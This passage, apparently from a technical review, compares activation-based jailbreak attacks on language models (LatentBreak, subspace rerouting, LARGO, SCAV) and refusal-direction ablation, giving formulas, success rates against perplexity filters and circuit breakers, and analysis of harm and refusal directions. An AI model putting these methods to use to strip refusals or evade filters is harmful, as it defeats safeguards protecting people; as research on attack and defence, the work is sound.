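| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 75.5% | 71.1% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.0% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 9.4% | 61.6% | 57.9% | 81.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 8.8% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 94.3% | 2.5% |
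| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.3% | 33.3% | 27.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 8.2% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.6% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R2D2 | 1.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 0.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LatentBreak's highest success rate was on Qwen 7B, but that model already gave harmful answers to 43.4% of the requests with no attack, so LatentBreak added only 44 percentage points. Its gain on Mistral 7B, from 17.0% to 75.5%, was larger. It succeeded much less often on models that refused almost everything without an attack, with rates of 28.3% on Llama 3 8B and 10.7% on gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model and the newest in the test.

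Even the figure for Llama 3 8B is uncertain. In another of the paper's tables, which shows averages over three random seeds, it is 19.5%, and the figure for Phi-3 mini is 49.1% instead of 61.6%. The figures for the other models barely differ between the two tables.

Before filtering, SAA did better than LatentBreak on eight of the 13 models. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 91.2% of requests, more than three times as many as LatentBreak. With the filter, SAA's success rate on that model fell to zero, while LatentBreak still succeeded on 23.9% of requests. LatentBreak's advantage comes from its resistance to the filter and its results on models with extra safety training. SAA and GCG almost never succeeded against R2D2 and the two circuit-breaker models, where LatentBreak's success rate was between 5.7% and 23.9%.

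That second advantage partly reflects which attacks LatentBreak was compared with. Mura and colleagues also tested PAIR and TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request using only the target model's replies, not its activations. Against R2D2, PAIR succeeded on 57.2% of requests and TAP on 78.6%, compared with 22.0% for LatentBreak. After filtering, all three succeeded on about 20%. Resistance to nonsense suffixes evidently doesn't mean resistance to rewording. On the three other models in this comparison, LatentBreak succeeded more often than PAIR and TAP, with and without the filter.

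The results also depend on which model computes the perplexity. Mura and colleagues compared 13 models and used the one that caught the most attacks, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. SAA's average success rate after filtering was 0.8% with this model, but 18.9% with the ordinary Llama 3 8B. With the ordinary model, AutoDAN, which evolves long role-play templates, had a success rate of 25.9%, and LatentBreak still had the highest at 38.1%, but by a much smaller margin.

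The order can reverse when the filter averages perplexity over the whole prompt and uses the victim model itself to compute it. On Llama 3 8B, SAA kept its full 91.2% because its long template hid the suffix, while LatentBreak fell from 28.3% to 10.7%. On Gemma 7B, LatentBreak fell from 59.8% to zero. LatentBreak's prompts are only about 20 tokens long, so a few unusual synonyms strongly affect the average. A company could run both filters, since each catches prompts that the other misses.

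### Do the activations help?

The best evidence that they do comes from a variant called LogitBreak. Mura and colleagues kept the word replacements and the check on intent but changed the score. LogitBreak gives a better score to wordings that make an agreeing opening such as "Sure" more likely, which requires output probabilities but no activations. They compared LogitBreak with the original method on 50 harmful requests.

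| Model | No attack | LogitBreak | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Vicuna 13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |

LatentBreak did better on all seven models, by at least 30 percentage points on five of them. Since both versions choose from the same kinds of synonyms, rewording can't explain the whole difference. The difference may also arise because an agreeing first word poorly predicts the rest of the response, while the activation summarises how the model represents the request.

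The comparison may favour LatentBreak somewhat, because the researchers chose which layer to read in each model partly by testing the attack on 50 AdvBench requests, and the comparison also used 50 AdvBench requests. On Llama 2 7B, the difference is only three successes in 50 against none, but the gaps on the other models are hard to attribute to chance.

### Forward readings and gradients

LatentBreak runs the model on a candidate prompt, reads the activation and compares it with a stored average. The attacker only needs to run the model forward and see an intermediate result. The published algorithm uses no gradients.

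A gradient gives an attacker much more information than a forward reading, which scores only one candidate that the attacker has already thought of. The gradient estimates which token replacements would improve the score, covering every position and every token in the vocabulary at once. Computing it normally requires the weights, so *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes gradient-based attacks as white-box. Its grey-box attackers have neither parameters nor gradients.

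Three other attacks use a model's internals to find prompts, and they fall on different sides of this line. They are subspace rerouting, from *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025); the attack in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025); and the attack in *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025).

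| Attack | Access during the search | What the search aims for | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBreak | Forward readings | An activation closer to the harmless average | The request with some words replaced |
| Activation-guided local editing | Forward readings | Activations that a probe classes as "not refused" and "benign" | A rephrased and edited request |
| Subspace rerouting | Gradients | Activations on the "accepted" side at several layers | The request plus a short string of tokens |
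| LARGO | Gradients | A more likely agreeing reply | The request plus a fluent but unrelated passage |

### Subspace rerouting

Winninger and colleagues start from a contrast like the one in the previous attacks, between activations on harmful requests and on matching harmless ones. They define an "acceptance subspace" at each of several layers, a region where activations don't lead to refusal. The search then minimises

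L = Σₖ αₖ dₖ(eₖ, Eₖ)

where eₖ is the activation at the k-th chosen layer, Eₖ is the acceptance region there, dₖ measures how far the activation is from that region, and αₖ is a weight. The search changes only the tokens of a suffix, and gradients of L indicate which changes look promising.

In one version, a trained probe defines the region, and the suffix must make the probe classify the request as harmless. In another, the region is the side of the refusal direction where r̂ · e is negative. Results on four small models follow.

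| Model | No attack | GCG | Rerouting with probes | Rerouting with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 54% |

Both GCG and subspace rerouting use gradients, so the large difference between them on the Llama models suggests that the choice of target matters. This agrees with the comparison between LatentBreak and LogitBreak. The trained probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction, so it is harder to explain why they did so much better on three of the models. The researchers suspected a poor choice of objective but had not settled the question. A third version, which tried to weaken the attention heads most responsible for refusal, did much worse on the three models where its results were meaningful.

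A model can still refuse a prompt whose activations look harmless at one layer. In a further experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the search first targeted a single middle layer. The probe at that layer classified the requests as harmless, but the activations drifted back to the harmful side in later layers and the model refused every request. When the search also targeted a late layer, 54% of attacks worked, and when it targeted three layers spread through the model, all of them did.

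Even when a model answers a request, the answer may not be useful. The data for the probes contained many requests about hacking and few about other kinds of harm. Some suffixes led models to discuss bombs and then write harmless Python classes named "Bomb".

### Activations that a prompt can produce

Winninger and colleagues compared rerouting with steering on the same model, which bears on the claim that prompts expose more realistic weaknesses. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on 60 harmful requests in four ways: unchanged, with random tokens added, with suffixes from the search, and with steering at the same four layers the search had targeted. The search's suffixes kept the activations on the non-refusing side of the refusal direction throughout the network, even at layers the search had not targeted, whereas with steering the activations moved back towards refusal between interventions.

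They then measured how far each set of activations was from those of the unchanged runs. In later layers, the search's suffixes moved activations about as far from normal as random suffixes did. Steered activations stayed clearly separate. The researchers suspect that steering pushes the model into states that no prompt could produce. If so, its success might be weak evidence of how the model handles real inputs.

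The steering in this experiment was stronger than directional ablation, though, because it reversed the component along the refusal direction instead of removing it. In the two-dimensional example, reversal would send (5, 5) to (−3.4, −6.2), while ablation sends it to (0.8, −0.6). Ablation at every layer also keeps the component from returning between interventions. The experiment shows that strong, intermittent steering produces unusual activations in one small model, which is weaker than the general claim.

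A prompt can produce ordinary activations in the model's later layers and still read as nonsense to a person or be flagged by a perplexity filter. With very short suffixes on Llama 3.2 1B, the search gave readable sequences in only about a third of cases.

### Activation-guided local editing

The attack by Wang and colleagues stays on the forward side and produces readable text. It has two stages. First, a language model invents a conversation that could lead up to the harmful request and rephrases the request to fit. This stage uses no information from inside the victim model. In the second stage, the attacker makes small edits to the rephrased request, guided by probes that read the victim's activations. If z_ref and z_acc are one probe's scores for "refusal" and "non-refusal", the edits try to lower

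log( 1 + exp(z_ref − z_acc) )

which shrinks as the probe leans towards non-refusal. A similar score from a second probe separates malicious from benign prompts. A limit on semantic similarity keeps the edits from straying too far from the text of the first stage.

The attack succeeded on 68.5% to 89.0% of 200 HarmBench requests, depending on the model. It did better than ten other attacks on five of the six models and came second to AutoDAN on the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B. A perplexity filter simpler than the one in the LatentBreak tests reduced its success on Llama 3 8B only from 76% to 73%.

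These numbers are much higher than LatentBreak's 28.3% on the same model, but the two papers count successes differently. *Activation Surgery* warns that success rates are not always comparable between papers because researchers define a successful jailbreak in different ways. Wang and colleagues were stricter in one respect, since they counted only the highest score out of five as a success. But they prepared 25 prompts for each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. Their breakdown of all 5,000 prompts for Llama 3 8B implies that about 13.5% of individual prompts succeeded.

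It is also unclear how much the activations contributed. When the researchers added the stages one at a time, the first stage, which doesn't read activations, raised the success rate most, and the edits guided by activations raised it less. Success dropped sharply on most models without the rephrasing but barely changed without the invented conversation. So although the attack has higher success rates than LatentBreak, it is weaker evidence that reading activations helps.

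Llama 3 8B often refused to do the rephrasing, so Wang and colleagues used an "uncensored" model, one with weakened refusals, for that step. Anyone can download such a model, so this is no great obstacle for an attacker, but it means the supposedly read-only attack relied on a model that someone else had modified.

### LARGO

LARGO is about "latent" optimisation, but it doesn't measure refusal at all. It works on the input embeddings, the vectors into which a model turns its tokens before the first layer. The attacker appends a block of free vectors z to the embedded request q and uses gradients to minimise

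L(z) = −log P(agreeing reply | q, z)

This is essentially GCG's goal, except that the vectors can take any values, not just those of real tokens. The model then turns the optimised vectors into words, as if summarising a message. If the resulting passage doesn't work as a suffix, it becomes the starting point for another round.

LARGO's final prompt is ordinary text, but its search feeds the model vectors that no sequence of tokens would produce. The attacker therefore has to control the start of the residual stream as well as compute gradients. Subspace rerouting is closer to read-only access because it always runs the model on real tokens.

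On 200 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, LARGO succeeded on 42% by keyword scoring, compared with 39% for GCG and 18% for AutoDAN. This keyword scoring was stricter than usual because an answer also had to contain key terms from the request. Success rates still fell to 28% for LARGO and 25.5% for GCG when the researchers rescored the answers with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4 rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. LARGO's gain over GCG on this model was mostly in fluency, as its successful suffixes had an average perplexity of 65, compared with about 3,250 for GCG's. On Llama 2 13B, the gap in success was larger, with 51% for LARGO and 20% for GCG by keyword scoring.

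The passages read like unrelated office messages or arithmetic problems, so they might work simply by confusing the model. Li, Wang and Mao tested this by having the model put random vectors into words. The resulting passages were also readable, but succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B. The optimised passages therefore have some property that random ones lack, but the experiment doesn't show whether they suppress the refusal direction, draw attention away from the harmful words, or work in some other way.

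## Whether refusal is one removable direction

Directional ablation works only if an attacker can find a component of the activations that refusal depends on. Prompt searches that read activations need something looser: as a request's activations get closer to those of harmless requests, the model should become less likely to refuse. Discussions of both methods often run together three different claims:

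- Changing activations along one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses.
- That direction is the only thing inside the model that controls refusal.
- The direction represents refusal itself, as opposed to harm or particular words.

The experiments by Arditi and colleagues strongly support the claim that removing one direction is enough to remove refusals, at least in the models they tested. They are much weaker evidence that no other direction would work, or that this one represents refusal. The researchers kept one candidate per model, didn't search for separate directions that would also work, and left open what the vector represents.

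### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did search for other directions. Instead of averaging activations, they started with a random vector r and used gradients to improve it, minimising a weighted sum of three terms:

L(r) = λ₁L(ablate) + λ₂L(add) + λ₃L(retain)

The ablation term is low when ablating r makes the model answer harmful requests. The addition term is low when adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. The last term is low when ablating r doesn't change the model's answers to harmless requests.

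On Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the resulting vectors worked about as well as a difference in means for ablation, and better on average for subtraction. They also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unmodified, 47.8 after ablating the difference in means, and 51.4 after ablating the new vector. Some of the TruthfulQA loss that Arditi and colleagues found therefore comes from the choice of vector.

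The researchers then looked for whole families of directions. They searched for perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

controls refusal. These combinations form a concept cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and infinitely many others.

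To test a cone, they ablated 256 directions sampled from it, one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective at removing refusals as the number of dimensions increased. In the Qwen2.5 family, this happened faster in the smaller models.

Even a very simple mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose a later layer adds the two coordinates of the activation, and the model refuses whenever the sum is above 6. The harmful request at (5, 5) has a sum of 10, so the model refuses it.

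| Direction ablated | Activation afterwards | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 10 | Refusal |
| (1, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | Answer |
| (0, 1) | (5, 0) | 5 | Answer |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | Answer |

Three directions work here, two of them perpendicular, even though the model makes only one decision. So finding a cone of such directions doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

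Wollschläger and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They first showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Ablating a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means also shrank the component along the difference in means in later layers, and vice versa. They then searched for "representationally independent" directions, meaning that ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

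They found several such directions. Each removed more refusals than a random vector, though the directions found later were weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better with each one added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain.

This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. It's weaker evidence for several separate refusal mechanisms, since a later step could add up several independent signals, as in the example. All the searches also used the same target answers and refusals, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

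### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than danger, for example because a question is incomplete or a task requires a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six covered safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two covered things the model can't do, two covered unclear or unanswerable questions, and one covered harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

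On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety and policy directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations on 200 test prompts, half of which called for a refusal. The unmodified model handled half of each group correctly. On Gemma, steering raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts that called for a refusal and 93–100% on the harmless ones, so accuracy stayed at about 50% for every direction. Results on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests was clearly weaker.

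At these strengths, nearly all the directions made the model refuse almost everything, so their results could hardly have differed. But the researchers also tried weaker steering and report the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The style of the refusals did differ. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

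The two-dimensional example shows how different directions can have the same effect. The average harmless request is (1, 1), with a sum of 2. Adding (6, 0) gives (7, 1), and adding (0, 6) gives (1, 7). The added vectors are perpendicular, but both raise the sum to 8 and cause a refusal. The resulting activations differ, so later layers could produce differently worded refusals.

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features were active for many kinds of refusal, while others were active only for one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features again raised correct and mistaken refusals together. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of features with a shared core.

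Ablation showed larger differences. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused after a single direction was ablated.

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistaken refusals | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
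| All 11 categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

One reason may be that steering can make up for a poorly chosen direction with more strength. Ablation can't be strengthened this way, because it removes only the component along that direction already present in the request's activations. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which says that ablating a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals.

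The mixed direction is still a single vector, so its success supports the claim that one direction is enough to remove most refusals, provided that it comes from sufficiently varied examples. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be harder to remove this way. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the activations for these requests spread over more dimensions than those for refused harmful requests, so ablating a few directions might miss part of the signal.

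### Registering harm without refusing

A difference in means can mix harmfulness with refusal, because the refused requests are usually also the harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the first token, but closer to other answered requests at the second. The researchers concluded that the model represents harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

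Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represents. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

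This makes it unlikely that the refusal direction represents harm, since adding a direction that represents harm should have produced "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the model's assessment stayed the same, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing. In an example about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". When a reader raised the difference between saying "No" and declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" describes what the direction does, and that the direction may simply elicit words of refusal. The claim that it represents a decision to refuse is therefore still unproven.

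The separation explains how a model can detect harm and still comply. If it detects harm at one point and turns that into a refusal at another, an attack on the second step can leave the first intact. When the harm and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, ablating the refusal direction leaves a unit vector along the harm direction with √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of its length. Later layers may mix the directions, so the harm signal could still change there. But Arditi and colleagues found that an edited Llama 3 8B, when asked which requests to reject, picked the same ones as the original, which fits this explanation.

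Adversarial suffixes can have a similar effect. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a suffix can't change the activations over the request. It can only change how much information from the request reaches the template tokens. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks strongly reduced the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal.

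### Removing harm and refusal together

Zhang and Sun turned the same distinction into an attack. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, use one vector for detecting harm and another for carrying out a refusal. At a single layer, they remove the activation's component along the refusal vector r̂ and then subtract a fixed multiple of the harm vector v:

h′ = h − α(r̂ · h)r̂ − βv

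They compared the full attack with versions that used only one of the vectors, on Llama 2 7B with its standard chat template:

| Intervention | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Both vectors | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Refusal vector only | 1.3% | 73.0% |
| Harm vector only | 11.3% | 35.0% |

Using both vectors was clearly better, but the comparison doesn't rule out that one direction is enough. The version with only the refusal vector acted at one layer, so later layers could write the component back. Ablation at every layer prevents this. It's also unclear why the refusal vector alone worked on almost three quarters of HarmBench requests but almost none from AdvBench.

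The names "refusal vector" and "harm vector" also need some caution, because both vectors come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. For the refusal vector, each harmless request closely matches a harmful one, while the harmless requests for the harm vector are unrelated everyday instructions. Matching removes differences of topic, but it doesn't separate harm from refusal, because the harmful request in each pair is still normally the one the model refuses.

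A further result suggests that the two vectors overlap. Zhang and Sun report that success fell to about 2% when they reversed the order of the two steps. Subtracting the harm vector first gives

h − βv − α(r̂ · (h − βv))r̂ = h′ + αβ(r̂ · v)r̂

If the vectors are perpendicular, the extra term is zero and the order makes no difference. If the strengths were the same in both versions, the vectors can't have been perpendicular, and their overlap was large enough to decide whether the attack worked. This attack is therefore better evidence that two interventions can help than that they separately switch off detection and refusal.

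### When the harm signal falls too

Some successful prompts remove the harm signal. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct and 12 of the blunt, counting a version as answered if the model answered it in any of eight attempts.

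Karne then measured how far each request lay along a harm direction at its end, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harm signal. Requests that the model refused scored 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above ordinary harmless prompts, depending on the wording, while those it answered scored 1.2 to 1.5 above. Among the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one, the harm score fell by 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt and indirect versions. Scores along the refusal direction showed the same pattern.

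So softer wording can weaken the harm signal as well as its connection to refusal. This makes sense because rewording replaces the tokens from which the model computes harm, while a suffix leaves them in place. The signal didn't vanish, however, so the model arguably still represented some harm when it complied. *HARC* (2026) also reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the reply begins.

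Evidence from translated requests is mixed. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 385 harmful requests in 18 languages on three models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of them in the languages with the most training data, such as English and French, but with over 70% in the two groups of languages with the least. In the better-resourced of those two groups, which includes Hindi and Turkish, probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well. *Minionese* concludes that the harm signal was present but didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction. In some of the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the harm signal was close to undetectable in late layers.

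A probe can find differences that the model never uses, so an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model itself distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, these results make it unlikely that a single explanation covers all jailbreaks. Depending on the attack and the language, the harm signal, the step from that signal to refusal, or both can fail.

### Refusal and the chain of thought

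In reasoning models, refusal can also develop in the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a request before answering. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They computed a difference in mean activations at the end of the request and subtracted it while the model ran. In some versions they kept the chain of thought from the original refusal, and in others they removed it or let the model write a new one under steering.

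| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

A direction computed at the end of the chain of thought did only slightly better with the original text, at 43%. The original text can work against steering because the model is reading its own reasons for refusing. A compliant chain of thought made the model comply with almost half of the requests without steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that both the activations and the chain of thought carry refusal.

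Despite the paper's title, subtracting one direction produced 94% compliance when the model could write its own chain of thought. The experiment is evidence against the idea that refusal consists only of a direction at one moment, but not against the claim that changing that direction throughout a run is enough to remove refusal. An attacker steering such a model has no reason to preserve the original chain of thought.

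The evidence comes from one small model and 100 requests, and the researchers didn't test ablation at every layer. They also compared a few original chains of thought with their steered versions and noticed that the originals stressed ethical reasons, which the steered versions left out. They didn't check whether those reasons caused the refusals.

### How training changes the direction

If training determines how a model refuses, attackers may find a single removable direction in some models but not others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from a base model has only a limited effect on the post-trained version. So the direction that best controls refusal can change in later training, even though Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests.

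*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three training methods on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one.

In all three models, the refusal directions after plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. An attacker looking for the best layer might therefore find it harder to choose one in a model trained with reasoning, although the paper doesn't test this.

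To find which components caused refusals, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. In Llama, the most important component after plain fine-tuning was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning or ORPO, the MLPs mattered more. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under every training method, so which components matter depends on the architecture as well as the training.

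These differences affected steering, which the researchers used mostly to add refusals. On Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at the layers where it was most pronounced cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, compared with only 5.8 points at the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal. Gemma's scores on a set of MMLU questions stayed stable, but those of Llama with plain fine-tuning fell from 35.5% to zero as steering got stronger. Finding a refusal direction in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that steering along it will control refusals reliably or preserve the model's other abilities.

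In the one test that reduced refusals, steering lowered Gemma's mistaken refusals after ORPO from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a small rise in successful jailbreaks. This reduction is smaller than the near-total removal that Arditi and colleagues reported, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma test used harmless requests and its researchers didn't ablate the direction at every layer to see whether the models would answer harmful ones.

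ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so the researchers trained it on about 11,000 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. Some of the differences between training methods may therefore come from the data. The study shows that results from one model don't necessarily carry over to another with different training, but it doesn't identify a training method that resists ablation.

### What subtraction and prompt search require

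Subtraction and ablation require only that changing one direction is enough to suppress refusal. This has held up well in open-weight chat models, although success depends on the model, the examples and the layers. In November 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* still used a difference-in-means direction on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that adding and removing it had the intended effects.

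There is evidence that refusal involves more than one direction, but this offers little protection against someone with write access, who can ablate several. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that different directions worked on different requests. On Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and keeping the best answer beat the same number of random attempts with one direction, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts.

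Outside English, the extra directions may matter less. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five-dimensional cones to activations from their three models. Only the first direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages, and it failed in the languages with the least training data. But they fitted the cones to separate activations and didn't test whether ablating the directions changes the models' answers.

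Prompt search doesn't need refusal to be a single direction either. LatentBreak's distance score takes every direction into account. A search that targets only one direction could miss other signals that cause a refusal, but prompts can affect those signals too. Wollschläger and colleagues modified GCG so that its suffixes would also suppress a direction independent of the difference in means. The suffixes greatly suppressed that direction and succeeded on 36% of requests, about as many as ablating it did.

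What a direction represents matters more for prompt search than for ablation. Ablation leaves the request unchanged, but rewording can lower the harm signal either by softening the language or by changing what the user asks for. In Karne's experiment, softer wording unlocked 344 requests. Two graders compared the answers with the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of them. An attacker can't tell from the activations alone whether rewording has changed the request or only softened its language, so a search that uses them needs a separate check on intent, as LatentBreak has.

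## What each method obtains from the same model

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, but two studies tested both steering and prompt search on the same model.

### One classifier, two attacks

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, built both attacks from one classifier, in a framework they call SCAV. They recorded activations for 140 malicious and 140 safe instructions and trained a linear classifier at each layer. It estimates the probability that the model regards a request as malicious:

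P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here e is the activation, and training sets the vector w and the constant b. The estimate is one half on the flat boundary w · e + b = 0, which is perpendicular to w. In Llama 2 and Vicuna, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new instructions, except in the early layers. They were much less accurate on Alpaca, a model without safety training. This result is in some tension with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

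To attack by changing activations, the researchers look for the smallest change that brings the estimate down to a low threshold P₀. Moving parallel to the boundary doesn't affect the estimate, so the shortest route runs straight across it, along w:

e′ = e + ε w/‖w‖, where ε = (log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − b − w · e) / ‖w‖

If the estimate is already below the threshold, the activation stays as it is.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −19.5, which puts the boundary halfway between the harmful and harmless averages. For the harmful request at (5, 5), w · e + b is 15.5, so the classifier is almost certain that the request is malicious. With a threshold of 1%, the logarithm is −4.6 and ε = (−4.6 − 15.5)/5 = −4.02, which moves the activation to (2.59, 1.78). The average harmless request, at (1, 1), is far below the threshold and doesn't move, whereas both subtraction and ablation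 would shift it.

The attack works through the layers in order, skipping those where the classifier is inaccurate. When the researchers changed a single layer, later layers gradually restored the estimate. Changing several neighbouring layers prevented this.

For the prompt attack, the classifier scores candidate prompts instead:

score(S) = P(e_S) × ‖e_S − e‖

Here e is the last-layer activation for the request alone, and e_S is the activation with the attack prompt S added. Lower scores are better. The first factor rewards prompts that make the request look safe, and the second penalises large movements, which the researchers expected to harm the answer. A prompt that changed nothing would therefore get a perfect score of zero. The search is borrowed from AutoDAN and needs no gradients. The formula presumably works in practice because the search starts from a jailbreak template that already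 moves the activation a long way.

### Useful answers from Llama 2

Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT. GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the request and whether it was useful, meaning the person asking could act on it immediately. Each cell below gives the AdvBench figure first, then the StrongREJECT figure.

| Model and attack | No refusal phrase | Answered | Useful | Language flaws |
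|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, activations changed | 100% / 100% | 96% / 98% | 92% / 96% | 2% / 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompts | 54% / 60% | 60% / 46% | 44% / 40% | 52% / 44% |
| Llama 2 13B, activations changed | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 96% / 98% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama 2 13B, prompts | 72% / 54% | 46% / 48% | 28% / 46% | 58% / 42% |

Changing activations produced at least twice as many useful answers as only reading them in every comparison. Human raters judged 92% and 90% of those answers from the 7B model useful. On AdvBench, they found language flaws in 12% of the answers, while GPT-4 found them in 2%.

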